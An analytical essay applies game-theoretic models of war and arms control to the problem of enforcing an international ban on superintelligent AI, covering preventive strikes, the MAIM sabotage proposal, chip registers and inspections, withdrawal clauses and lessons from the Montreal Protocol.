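War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably end should prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explained why they might fight anyway. One reason is a commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise to keep a deal. It can offer generous terms today, but nobody can hold it to them once it is strong enough to demand better ones. Its declining rival can foresee this and may fight while it still has the advantage.

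In Fearon's account, the declining state fears having to accept worse peace terms later. It can fear this even if it doesn't expect an attack or think its rival is greedy or dishonest. In 1914, for example, German leaders worried about the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have liked to promise not to push Austria too hard in the Balkans, but once its army was stronger, it would have been tempted to push anyway. Fearon thinks this problem made Germany more willing to risk war, though it did not cause the war by itself.

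A simple version of his model shows when a declining enforcer would strike. Suppose it and a rival divide benefits worth 1 each year, such as chips and influence over the rules. If the enforcer fights, it gets a share p of the benefits every year from then on, minus a yearly cost c for the damage. Its share would be p1 if it fought this year and p2 if it fought later, and δ is again the weight it gives to next year. It strikes if:

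(p1 − c)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ(p2 − c)/(1 − δ)

The left side is the value of fighting now, and the right side is the best peace the rival can credibly offer. The rival can hand over all of this year's benefits, but from next year it will give the enforcer only as much as the enforcer could then get by fighting.

Let c be 0.1, δ be 0.9 and p1 be 0.9.

| Enforcer's share if it fights next year (p2) | Value of fighting now | Value of the best peace on offer | Does it strike? |
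|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 8.0 | 8.02 | No |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 7.3 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 4.6 | Yes |

The speed of the decline matters more than its eventual size. If the enforcer's share fell from 0.9 to 0.5 at a rate of 0.02 a year, the fall would take twenty years, and the enforcer would not do better by fighting in any of them. To keep the peace, though, the rival would have to leave the enforcer 98 per cent of the benefits in the first year.

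In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found that bargaining breaks down in several kinds of conflict when power shifts, within one period, by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In a later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell admitted that such a breakdown seems to require a very large shift. A state that sees itself falling behind can usually slow its decline by spending more on arms. An AI ban would weaken that remedy, because the enforcer could improve its permitted tools but could not answer a secret project with a more advanced general system of its own.

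A slow loss of the lead in chips would therefore give the enforcer little reason to attack. A hidden project close to superintelligence would give it more reason, since it might expect its share to fall from 0.9 to almost nothing within months. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to this situation and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. That conclusion depends on how quickly governments expect the balance of power to shift. A government that expected advanced AI to shift it over decades would have less reason to strike.

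The enforcer's choice also depends on how much damage a war would do (c). If the rival had nuclear weapons, c might be 1 or more. Fighting would then be worth −1 to the enforcer, so it would prefer peace however badly it expected to do later.

Even a stable balance can lead to war if it is too expensive to maintain. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. In Powell's model, at least one of two very patient states prefers war if fighting would destroy a smaller share of their resources than they spend on deterring each other. An enforcer that had to search more buildings every year might start to consider war for the same reason, even against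 a rival it could still hold back.

### A test with students

Governments' patience is hard to measure, so Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), tested Fearon's model in a laboratory. In each round, one student (A) proposed how to divide a one-point prize with another (B), who accepted or rejected the offer. If B rejected it, a lottery gave one of them the whole prize in that round and every later one, and each lost 0.2 points. B's chance of winning the lottery was 70 per cent in the first round and 30 per cent from the second round on. B therefore represented the declining power, and rejecting the first offer represented a preventive war.

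After each round, a computer decided at random whether the pair would continue. For 36 students the chance of another round was 30 per cent, and for another 36 it was 70 per cent. Each student played everyone else in a session of twelve, then played them all again. The experimenter picked one of the two sets of games at random and paid the students a dollar for each point they had earned in it.

In theory, with a short future A should offer B 0.73 of the first prize, and B should accept. With a long future, B should reject even an offer of the whole prize, because it would lose too much in later rounds. These are the shares of first offers that B rejected in the second set of games:

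| Offers to B in the first round | 30% chance of continuing | 70% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | 51% | 63% |
| At least 0.5 | 45% | 61% |
| At least 0.7 | 35% | 61% |

The students fought more when the future was longer, as the model predicts, and the difference was clearest for generous offers. Across all offers, the difference was small enough that chance might explain it, and in the first set of games there was no such difference. The students seem to have learned the logic of the game as they played. Their behavior was still far from the theory's prediction that nobody would fight when the future was short and everybody would when it was long. One reason is that A offered too little. With a short future, its offers averaged 0.63 even in the second set of games.

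A longer future helps cooperation when the threat of retaliation holds a deal together, but Tingley's result suggests it can undermine cooperation when power is shifting. In the earlier example, an enforcer with a δ of 0.3 would not strike even if it expected its share to drop to 0.5, because peace would be worth 1.17 to it and fighting only 1.14. With a δ of 0.9, it would strike. So a government that cares a great deal about the distant future, as a committed supporter of an AI ban presumably does, may be the most tempted to attack. But governments might be able to inspect each other or agree to slow the shift in power, which Tingley's players could not do.

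### Attacking a programme

The United States considered a preventive attack when China was close to building a nuclear bomb. According to the National Security Archive (2001), a research institute in Washington, President Kennedy and his advisers discussed bombing China's nuclear sites or sending in covert paramilitary teams, and American officials raised preventive action with the Taiwanese. Origins, a history magazine, reports that the United States also sounded out the Soviet ambassador on whether Moscow would tolerate an attack. Moscow did not take up the idea, and historians still disagree about how seriously Kennedy meant it. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one on 16 October.

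Part of the reason was that American officials did not expect the bomb to change much. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) describes a study which concluded that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove the "basic asymmetry" between the two countries. The study predicted border wars and support for revolutionaries, much as before, and recommended no change in policy. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, received it well, though the article's title probably overstates its effect. In terms of the example, Washington expected its share to fall from 0.9 to something like 0.88. An enforcer that thought superintelligence decisive could not assume that its loss would be so small.

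Other governments have attacked their rivals' nuclear programmes. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Syria did not rebuild, but Iraq then developed a larger and more secret enrichment programme. Inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

After the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. American estimates of the delay to Iran's programme ranged from a few months to two years. The strikes damaged the known sites but made it harder to find out what Iran did next.

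An attack on an AI project might delay it for longer if the enforcer also controlled the supply of chips, because the victim could not easily replace lost chips. But the engineers would keep their knowledge, and they could have copied the model to another site. Force therefore looks most attractive against a state with one or two large data centres, no nuclear weapons and no chip industry. China, the rival most likely to end an American lead, has many large data centres, nuclear weapons and a chip industry.

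A strike on one state's project could make other states either more or less likely to comply with the ban. Take the government that saw a 10 per cent chance of disaster. It complied because complying was worth 20 to it, while building in secret, with a 50 per cent chance of getting caught, was worth 10. Suppose it sees the enforcer bomb another state's project, and now expects to lose 100 if it gets caught, rather than 50. Building in secret is then worth −15, so it has more reason to comply. But if it also decides that inspectors pick targets for bombers, and shuts the inspectors out, its chance of getting caught might fall to 25 per cent. Building in secret is then worth 27.5, and it cheats. A strike would therefore deter other states only if the enforcer could still see what they were doing afterwards.

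### Sabotage as a standing threat

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of such attacks to prevent a race. It calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, every state would expect its rivals to sabotage any project to dominate them through AI before it finished, so none would try.

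The threats escalate in stages. A state begins by spying on a rival's developers, then covertly sabotages training runs or steals models. If that fails, it openly launches cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then bombs data centres, and finally threatens things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because sabotage is fairly easy and protection is very expensive. A data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

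They have little faith in a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and, without ways to verify it, each side would suspect the other of secret work. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged", they write. But the threat they propose could support a ban as well as replace one, and a state does not need a lead to make it. A country two years behind in AI could still bribe an engineer or fire a missile at a data centre. That country could also use the threat against the enforcer, which few other methods of enforcement allow.

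Critics doubt that governments would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), pointed out that a state watching data centres and chips could miss a breakthrough in algorithms, or attack a harmless project by mistake. David Abecassis, who also worked on the MIRI draft, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs clearer and earlier red lines. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about AI systems that do AI research without human help, but a rival might not notice this until it was too late. An AI ban could provide a better red line, since a limit on training compute is easier to check than an intention to dominate.

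Secret sabotage may also fail to deter. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often fail for innocent reasons, which gives a saboteur cover. But a government that blames its own engineers for a failed run has not learned that its rivals will stop it, so it may try again. Sabotage that the victim recognises deters better but is more likely to start a conflict.

Acting first may also be an advantage in cyber sabotage, because a state that finds an intruder in its network can throw it out. Fearon shows why such an advantage is dangerous. Suppose each of two states would win a conflict 70 per cent of the time if it struck first and 30 per cent if it struck second, and each would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. Each can expect 0.6 of the prize from striking first, so it needs at least that much to leave the other alone. Those shares add up to 1.2, so no division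 satisfies both. Repeated dealings do not help if the victim of a first strike may never recover.

Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce these risks by making the ladder of responses public, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them. They compare an understanding not to fortify data centres with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. The comparison is less comforting than they suggest, because the United States left the treaty in 2002, when it was far stronger than Russia and wanted defences that the treaty banned.

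If this kind of deterrence worked, states would gain less by waiting for the enforcer to fall behind, since the threat against them would not weaken as its lead shrank. They might still wait for better algorithms, because once a dangerous project could fit into a small building, nobody would know what to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

### Breaking the ban to get back in front

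The enforcer of an AI ban would probably be well placed to cheat. It would have more chips than anyone else, it would know what inspectors tend to miss, and no stronger state could punish it. It could also cheat gradually, by licensing increasingly general systems as cyber defence tools.

In the earlier example, a government that saw a 10 per cent chance of disaster valued complying at 20, building alone without getting caught at 70, and a race with an equal rival at −20. Suppose the enforcer sees the same danger, and others can respond to its cheating only by starting their own projects. If q is the chance that they find out in time to race, cheating is worth 70 − 90q, so the enforcer gains from cheating if q is below about 56 per cent. If the chance of disaster were 20 per cent, q would have to be below 25 per cent. If the chance of disaster were 30 per cent, the enforcer would not cheat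 whatever the value of q.

These figures assume that the ban would otherwise last. If the enforcer expected its rivals to break the ban eventually and start a race, it would compare the payoff from cheating with −20 instead of 20. At a 10 per cent chance of disaster, it would then gain by cheating first unless it was certain that others would find out in time. A rival's preparations could therefore lead the enforcer to break the ban well before the rival planned to.

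The other members might stop complying even without proof that the enforcer was cheating. In the earlier example with two states that saw a 30 per cent chance of disaster, each complied only if it put the chance that the other was secretly building at no more than one in eight. An enforcer that kept widening its own exemptions could easily push suspicion above that level, even if it never trained a banned system. It would then lose the states that had complied out of fear of superintelligence and had not needed enforcement until then.

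The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had milder effects. It was legal, and the United States gave six months' notice. Russia announced the day after it took effect that it would no longer observe START II, a treaty on long-range nuclear missiles that had never come into force. But the two countries had signed another arms treaty weeks earlier, and they agreed on a further one in 2010. Russia could be patient because it still had enough missiles to overwhelm any American defence, whereas a state that learned of an American superintelligence project would have no such assurance.

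Breaking the ban is most tempting to an enforcer that believes the danger is low, thinks it could build advanced AI quickly and no longer expects other states to comply. If it did break the ban, other states would have no reason to keep waiting. They would have to race, accept the enforcer's terms or try to sabotage its project.

### Giving up some of the advantage early

G. John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that leading states have sometimes given up some gains early in order to keep more of them later. He studied the settlements after major wars, including those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A state that has just won such a war can dominate the others, withdraw, or try to use its power to build an order that others accept. If it chooses the last, it agrees to limits on its own power and gives weaker states a say through joint institutions. In return, they agree to rules that suit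 the leader and may still suit it after its power has faded.

Ikenberry thought the settlement of 1945 went furthest in this direction. He thought democracies have an advantage here because other governments can watch their debates and lobby their officials, and so have less reason to fear a sudden change of policy. That argument looks weaker since the United States withdrew from the Iran deal, because years of open debate did not prevent the withdrawal.

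Institutions of this kind would reduce the commitment problem if they made it harder for a rising state to go back on a deal. In the example where the enforcer's share was about to drop to 0.5, the enforcer could expect only 0.4 a year from later peace. It would prefer peace to fighting only if an institution reliably gave it about 0.78 a year, nearly twice as much. A rising state would be unlikely to concede that much for long.

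Slowing the shift in power would be easier. Fearon notes that a rising state may want to limit its own growth to keep its rivals from attacking. He sees a precedent in the old European custom of compensation, under which a state that gained territory was expected to let the others gain some too. A state catching up in AI might similarly agree to build up its chip stock more slowly if the enforcer shared computing power or gave up some of its exemptions.

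A rising state might agree to a lot. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that in Fearon's and Powell's models rising states have an interest in peace, because peace allows their power to grow. They also note exceptions, such as Germany and Japan in the Second World War, which were weak and rising when they went to war. A state might likewise refuse to wait if it thought the ban was keeping it weak.

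Ikenberry's critics doubt that leading states restrain themselves as much as he suggests. In a 2001 review of the book, Randall Schweller argued that the post-war institutions did little to bind the United States when it wanted to act alone. The 1945 order is also an imperfect match for an AI ban because it tied the United States to its allies and occupied former enemies, while its main rival, the Soviet Union, stayed outside. The 1815 settlement is a closer match because it included rival great powers, but they had just fought a long war together against France. A lead in AI would not by itself create that kind of shared experience.

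Acting early is not enough either. The Baruch Plan came early and still failed, partly because the United States would have disarmed last. A state enforcing an AI ban would probably have to accept limits at the same time as its rivals. It would find this easier if it feared superintelligence more than it valued being ahead.

Sharing the benefits would delay cheating somewhat. In the earlier example, the chance of getting caught started at 90 per cent and fell by ten points a year, and a government that put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent found building worthwhile in year 5. If the enforcer shared enough to raise the value of complying from 20 to 30, building would become worthwhile in year 6. If it instead traded its concessions for inspection rights that halved the yearly fall in the chance of detection, building would become worthwhile in year 10, and if it did both, in year 12. A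 declining enforcer would therefore do better to use its bargaining power to secure lasting access to other states' data centres than to get one more year of better terms. It would have to secure that access while other states still had something to fear from refusing.

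## Could a ban be built to need its enforcer less over time?

Even if an enforcer secures access to other states' data centres while it is strong, it has to settle who will inspect them later, who will punish violators and who will revise the rules as AI changes. If it does all of this alone, the ban weakens as the enforcer does. Inspectors, other governments or the hardware could take over parts of the work. Each arrangement has drawbacks, and some would shrink the enforcer's lead faster.

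### Inspectors, registers and monitored chips

A register of chips is about as useful to a state with average AI as to the leading state. Under the MIRI draft, each member tells a joint technical body the location, type and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above the size limit, updates the list every 90 days, and gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Even broken chips stay on the register until inspectors certify their destruction. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA as a precedent. It has over 1,400 cameras, 400 sensors and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites worldwide.

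*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into preventing misuse at monitored sites, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. It expects only the search for hidden chips to become unmanageable as the compute needed for a violation falls. At monitored sites, inspectors can cut the power if they cannot tell what the chips are doing. New chips come from so few factories that members could track each chip or stop production. But a small hidden site is hard to find because it looks like any other building.

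Better AI tools help an enforcer most in finding hidden sites. But if monitors track every new chip, the ban's members need to search only for chips made before the ban. The enforcer could do most of that searching while its technological lead was greatest, so losing the lead later would matter less.

Finding the world's existing AI chips would be a big search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15 per cent. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with spies and legal powers could do much better. If they still missed 1 per cent, about 200,000 chips would stay hidden. That is enough for 200 sites of 1,000 chips, and if each chip were as fast as an H100, each site could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in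 about twelve days.

Inspections of suspected sites would be scarce too. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 a year in any one country. In the earlier example, software with a 1 per cent false alarm rate flagged about 100 innocent buildings, which would take inspectors five years to check. If the software raised a tenth as many false alarms, checking them would take about six months.

Hardware could replace some inspectors, but in 2026 the most useful mechanisms are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the most feasible mechanisms mainly help with monitoring and administrative enforcement. The ones a treaty needs most are still in research and development: meters on the chip that count its operations, proofs that a developer trained a model as it claims, and hardware off-switches. Scher and colleagues rely on an older estimate that chip security able to withstand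 a capable state would take two to five years to develop. They are optimistic that engineers could add it to existing chips in another year or two, if treaty members were already tracking those chips.

Simpler methods are closer to use. For example, a trusted server can time how long a signal takes to reach a chip and return. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using this to check where exported chips end up, and suggests that export controls could serve as a trial for later AI agreements. It also warns that such methods detect violations but cannot enforce compliance on their own.

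Rivals would also distrust any monitoring device the other side had built. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a "Secure Gateway Device" that would tap a data centre's network traffic and process it so that both sides could trust the record when they checked it later. This is only a schematic design so far, and until something like it works, verification mostly means having inspectors on site. If even they cannot be sure that a data centre is complying, switching off its chips is reliable, but it would give the owner a good reason to lobby against the ban.

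### What else inspectors would learn

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring under an arms agreement must be likely enough to expose cheating, but must not reveal so much that attacking becomes attractive to the other side. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

In their model, one state can arm in secret and another tries to watch it. If the watching state has only its own spies and satellites, a deal is possible when:

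δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance in each period that the watching state detects cheating, λ is the chance that one period's work produces the weapon, and k is the cost of that work. G is what the cheat gains from having the weapon, compared with getting caught and punished. S is what the two states together save with a deal, and δ is the weight they give to the next period. The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

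Let δ = 0.9, λ = k = 0.1, S = 1 and G = 5. A deal is then possible if τ is at least 0.32. If the weapon is worth 10 to the cheat, τ must be at least 0.88. If it is worth 12, even certain detection is not enough, because the cheat might succeed before anyone can respond.

A lead in spying tools keeps τ high without inspections. Once that lead is gone, the watching state needs inspectors and has to worry about what they reveal. Suppose a deal needs a τ of 0.32 and the invented figures below apply.

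| How the state watches | Chance of detecting cheating | What it would gain by attacking instead of keeping the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Spies and satellites only | 0.2 | −4 |
| Also inspectors at the gates | 0.4 | −1 |
| Also inspectors inside | 0.7 | +2 |

Only inspectors at the gates would work here. If they learned enough there to make an attack worth +1, no arrangement would.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. The most successful agreement of the period limited the building of large warships, which spies could check. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could watch from outside. After the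 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had no weapons programme to hide, but the inspections never convinced the world of that.

Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would pass everything it receives, including developers' code and data, to the United States and China. Each would see how the other trains its models, and the country with the better methods would lose more. The draft tries to protect the most sensitive sites by using fewer foreign inspectors and more automatic checks there, although Scher and colleagues admit that other members might find this unfair. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, If Anyone Builds It's version of the plan, would keep the details of declared training runs within the inspectorate unless it found a violation. That would protect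 secrets better but require the great powers to trust the inspectorate's judgement.

The civilian value of AI makes the problem worse. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the dilemma of states that want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up valuable civilian ones. An AI ban would have to let companies run existing models on the same chips that could train forbidden ones. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does. Inspectors could therefore check that the connections were slow without learning much about what the chips were working on. Better methods of training over slow connections would defeat this check, which is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research on such methods.

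As the enforcer declines, other states could accept its inspectors more safely, because it could no longer attack them successfully. But they would also have less reason to accept them. Uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can also make arms control between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). Argentina and Brazil fit this pattern, since they began inspecting each other under new civilian governments.

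### Sharing the power to punish

Scher and colleagues kept their American and Chinese council small so that it could respond quickly. If one country weakens, the other can take over much of the work, but each has a veto, so neither can use the council against the other.

*If Anyone Builds It* proposes a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A majority can order an inspection, and no member has a veto. The council could therefore act against a strong enforcer that cheated as well as against a rising state. But the United States and China would be less likely to join, because governments with no prospect of building superintelligence could send inspectors into American and Chinese laboratories.

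A vote to stop a project works only if someone can enforce it. A multi-sovereign proposal from 2026 therefore goes further and gives members the means to act, building on the idea of mutual sabotage behind MAIM. An international body would gather most of the world's advanced computing power at a few sites and lend AI to members for approved uses. Perhaps 30 per cent of the members, voting together, could switch the chips off. As a last resort, a state with suitable weapons could destroy a site, so the sites would be far from cities. A great power therefore could not protect a project merely by persuading most other members to ignore it.

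The low threshold would make it easier to stop a dangerous project, but also a harmless one. Suppose there are 20 members and each judges the evidence independently.

| Chance that each member votes to switch off | Chance of a shutdown if 6 votes are enough | Chance of a shutdown if it takes 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 41% |
| 30% | 58% | 2% |
| 10% | 1% | Less than 0.1% |

With a threshold of six, fairly strong evidence almost always leads to a shutdown, but weak evidence also leads to one more than half the time. Real members would vote in blocs, so six allies could threaten a shutdown to get their way on something else. And the proposal relies on off-switches that engineers have not yet made dependable.

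Sharing enforcement would also reduce the enforcer's lead. To judge the evidence for themselves, members would need the enforcer's detection software and its knowledge of what violations look like, and a member that planned to cheat could use both to test whether it would be caught. Suppose the chance of catching a cheat starts at 90 per cent and falls by ten points a year if the enforcer works alone, but drops immediately to 60 per cent and stays there if the enforcer shares these tools. In the earlier example, a government that saw a 10 per cent chance of disaster complied if the chance of getting caught was at least 42 per cent. That government would comply indefinitely if the enforcer shared its tools, but only until year 5 if the enforcer worked alone.

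That result assumes somebody can still punish violators. If members could only stop the offending project, they would have to catch violators at least 71 per cent of the time. Shared detection would then have to come with shared sanctions or an off-switch.

### When a member leaves

The MIRI draft has no end date. A member may leave on the same grounds as under the NPT, but during its twelve months' notice it must either put its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under the control of a council-approved party outside its territory or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues could not readily find a precedent for such strict terms.

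A state that left the agreement would still face "protective actions" if there were credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. Members promise in advance not to treat a measured protective action as a provocation or to retaliate. Such actions could work well against a small country that imports its chips, but they would be much harder to use against a peer of the enforcer.

The clause would give members a legal reason to act against a great power, but no new means to do it. Suppose China left in 2035 with its own chip industry and refused to dismantle anything. Nobody could make it ship its chips abroad. The United States could bomb the data centres only by risking nuclear war, and China would no longer be bound by the promise not to retaliate. Smaller members could impose sanctions or attempt sabotage, but would have little hope of stopping the project by force. The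 same would be true if the United States left.

Scher and colleagues concede that withdrawal is hard to prevent, since North Korea left the NPT and put up with the sanctions. They mention stronger measures that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters that would let either country permanently shut down the other's clusters. New chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep working. Members could place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew.

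These measures would be more useful against a peer because members would put them in place while everyone was still cooperating. Using them would require neither a lead in AI nor an air force. But a government would have to accept that a rival could disable computers on which its banks, hospitals and armed forces relied. The rival might threaten to do so in a dispute over trade or Taiwan, and a hacker might find a way to disable them first. A government would probably agree only if it feared superintelligence more than these risks.

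### Rules that can change

Better algorithms would weaken a fixed compute limit even if every member stayed in the agreement. The MIRI draft therefore lets the head of its technical body immediately lower the limit, reduce the permitted cluster size or widen the research restrictions if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and either the United States or China can block approval.

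A government waiting out the ban could benefit from this rule without breaking it, by vetoing each revision while progress in algorithms brought more capable systems within the legal limit. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, members would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year to keep its effect the same, and both great powers would have to consent each time.

It would help to reverse the default, so that the limit fell by a set percentage each year unless the council voted to stop it. A deadlock would then make the ban stricter. But the limit might fall faster than algorithms improved, and so prohibit harmless systems. It would also eventually fall so low that a few chips could reach it, and inspectors could no longer enforce it.

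Barbara Koremenos argued in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) that governments choose a limited duration and renegotiation when they are unsure how an agreement will divide the gains. They can then learn who benefits and adjust the terms. This is less useful when other changes make it hard to isolate the agreement's effects. In her main case, the NPT, the superpowers wanted a permanent treaty, but countries such as Italy and West Germany did not want to commit permanently to something untried. The 25-year term was a compromise that let members see how the treaty worked before they made it permanent.

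Koremenos's argument suggests that states would want an AI ban to have a limited term, because few agreements would divide the gains as unpredictably. But AI, chips and the military balance would all be changing at once, and a government might struggle to tell whether the ban or something else had hurt it. The parties would also gain or lose power while they were learning how the ban affected them. If the ban came up for renewal in 2036, a rising state would have a reason to wait for better terms, and the enforcer would have a reason to force a decision in 2035, as the Europeans did with Iran before their snapback power expired.

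The MIRI draft has no expiry date, so governments would have no final year to plan around. It provides for a review conference every three years, where members could learn how the ban was working, but only the council could amend it, by consensus. A state unhappy with the terms could force a renegotiation only by threatening to leave.

### Renting computing power

Members could also tie compliance to something a state needs every day. If a country rents supervised computing power, as the MIRI Technical Governance Team propose, its supplier can cut off access immediately, whereas a country that owns its chips can keep using them until they fail.

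Chips outside the system eventually fail. Suppose an outsider loses 20 per cent of its chips each year and cannot replace them. A stock of 100,000 falls to about 33,000 after five years and 11,000 after ten. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the remaining chips can do 2.4 times as much work after one year as the full stock could at the start. The outsider can do less each year only if efficiency grows by less than 25 per cent a year. So chip failure would help a ban much only if the ban had slowed research almost to a halt.

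Dependence on rented computing requires the members to control the supply of chips, but it does not require the enforcer to have better AI. It also gives the renter a reason to end that dependence. China has put far more effort into making its own chips since the United States began to restrict exports. The MIRI draft lets the council cap annual chip production so that members cannot build up stockpiles before leaving. If the United States and China each relied on the other for an essential part, neither could easily leave, but both have spent years trying to avoid such dependence.

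### How the Montreal Protocol came to enforce itself

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the best example of a ban that came to need little enforcement. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, because they damage the ozone layer. The original terms required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments later agreed that rich countries would stop almost completely by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and production of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99 per cent.

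The United States led the negotiations and would have gained from cutting CFCs whatever others did. Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), reports an official estimate that the protocol's benefits to the United States were about 170 times its costs, mostly because it would prevent skin cancer. If the country had acted alone, the benefits would still have been about 65 times the costs. A government that stopped its own work on superintelligence could not count on a similar benefit, because a rival might build it anyway.

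Trade restrictions helped bring other countries into the Montreal Protocol. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members or import certain products containing CFCs from them. Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that once enough countries had joined, those still outside did better by joining too. Suppose staying out saves a country $4 million but would cost it $10 million if all its trading partners were members, and that this cost rises in proportion to members' share of its trade. The country then prefers to join once members account for more than 40 per cent of its trade. The threat to restrict trade was believable because the restrictions also protected members' companies from competitors that still used CFCs.

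No single country had to keep up this pressure, which grew as more countries joined. An AI ban could use chips and trade in the same way, but only if countries stood to lose enough by staying out. If a government valued staying out at 40 for the chance to build superintelligence, losing 10 in trade would not persuade it to join, even if every other country had.

Poorer countries also received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, help from a fund paid for by richer ones. Its first budget was $160 million, plus $80 million if China and India joined, which both soon did. When Russia could not meet its deadline in the 1990s, donors paid to close its CFC factories, and production there ended in 2000. Donors could afford such payments because companies had found substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, had long resisted controls, but in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs, and it later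 sold replacements. Some of these were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

The protocol also has a better way of tightening its limits than the MIRI draft does. If members can't reach consensus, two thirds of them can impose deeper cuts in chemicals already covered, provided that majorities of both richer and poorer countries agree. The cuts then bind every member, and no country can veto them. Great powers might be less willing to accept this for AI than for refrigerants.

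In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of the chemical CFC-11 had risen by about 25 per cent since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The next year Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

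Nobody needed force or sanctions to end China's extra CFC-11 emissions. China had little to gain from protecting a few foam manufacturers, and it could not hide a gas that spreads through the atmosphere. Scientists in several countries could measure the gas without entering Chinese territory, so monitoring did not require inspections that might compromise China's security. A secret AI training run leaves no comparable trace in the air. A similar delay in stopping it would also be a much bigger problem, because six years of extra CFC-11 set back the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, while a secret AI project might need only months to succeed.

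### Could narrow tools be the substitute?

People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care about CFCs. Similarly, hospitals want better diagnoses and companies want secure software, and narrow tools might provide both. Companies that sold these tools would then profit from the ban, as DuPont profited from selling replacements for CFCs.

The earlier payoff example gives a rough idea of how good the substitute would have to be. In that example, a government valued complying at 20 and building in secret without getting caught at 70 if it saw a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If better tools raised the value of complying to 50, a 17 per cent chance of getting caught would be enough to deter it, down from 42 per cent. If they raised it to 70, the government would comply without enforcement. But if it valued a successful superintelligence at 1,000 instead of 100, complying would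 have to be worth 880 to have the same effect.

Narrow tools may never be worth that much to a government that wants superintelligence for power. A good military tool may be useless against a rival's superintelligence, whereas a refrigerator with a new coolant works just as well if the neighbours keep their old one. Businesses might also want generality, because a system that could do any office job would be worth more to an employer than a collection of specialist tools that still needed people to do everything in between.

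Developing the substitute could also bring a state closer to the banned technology. Training large specialist systems would give a country the chips, engineers and methods it needed for a general one, whereas making a new refrigerant did not help DuPont make a more dangerous CFC. Because some of the best specialist abilities come from general models, Aguirre's higher compute cap would allow much better substitutes than MIRI's. That would give states less reason to break the ban, but the higher cap would also leave them with less work to do if they decided to break it.
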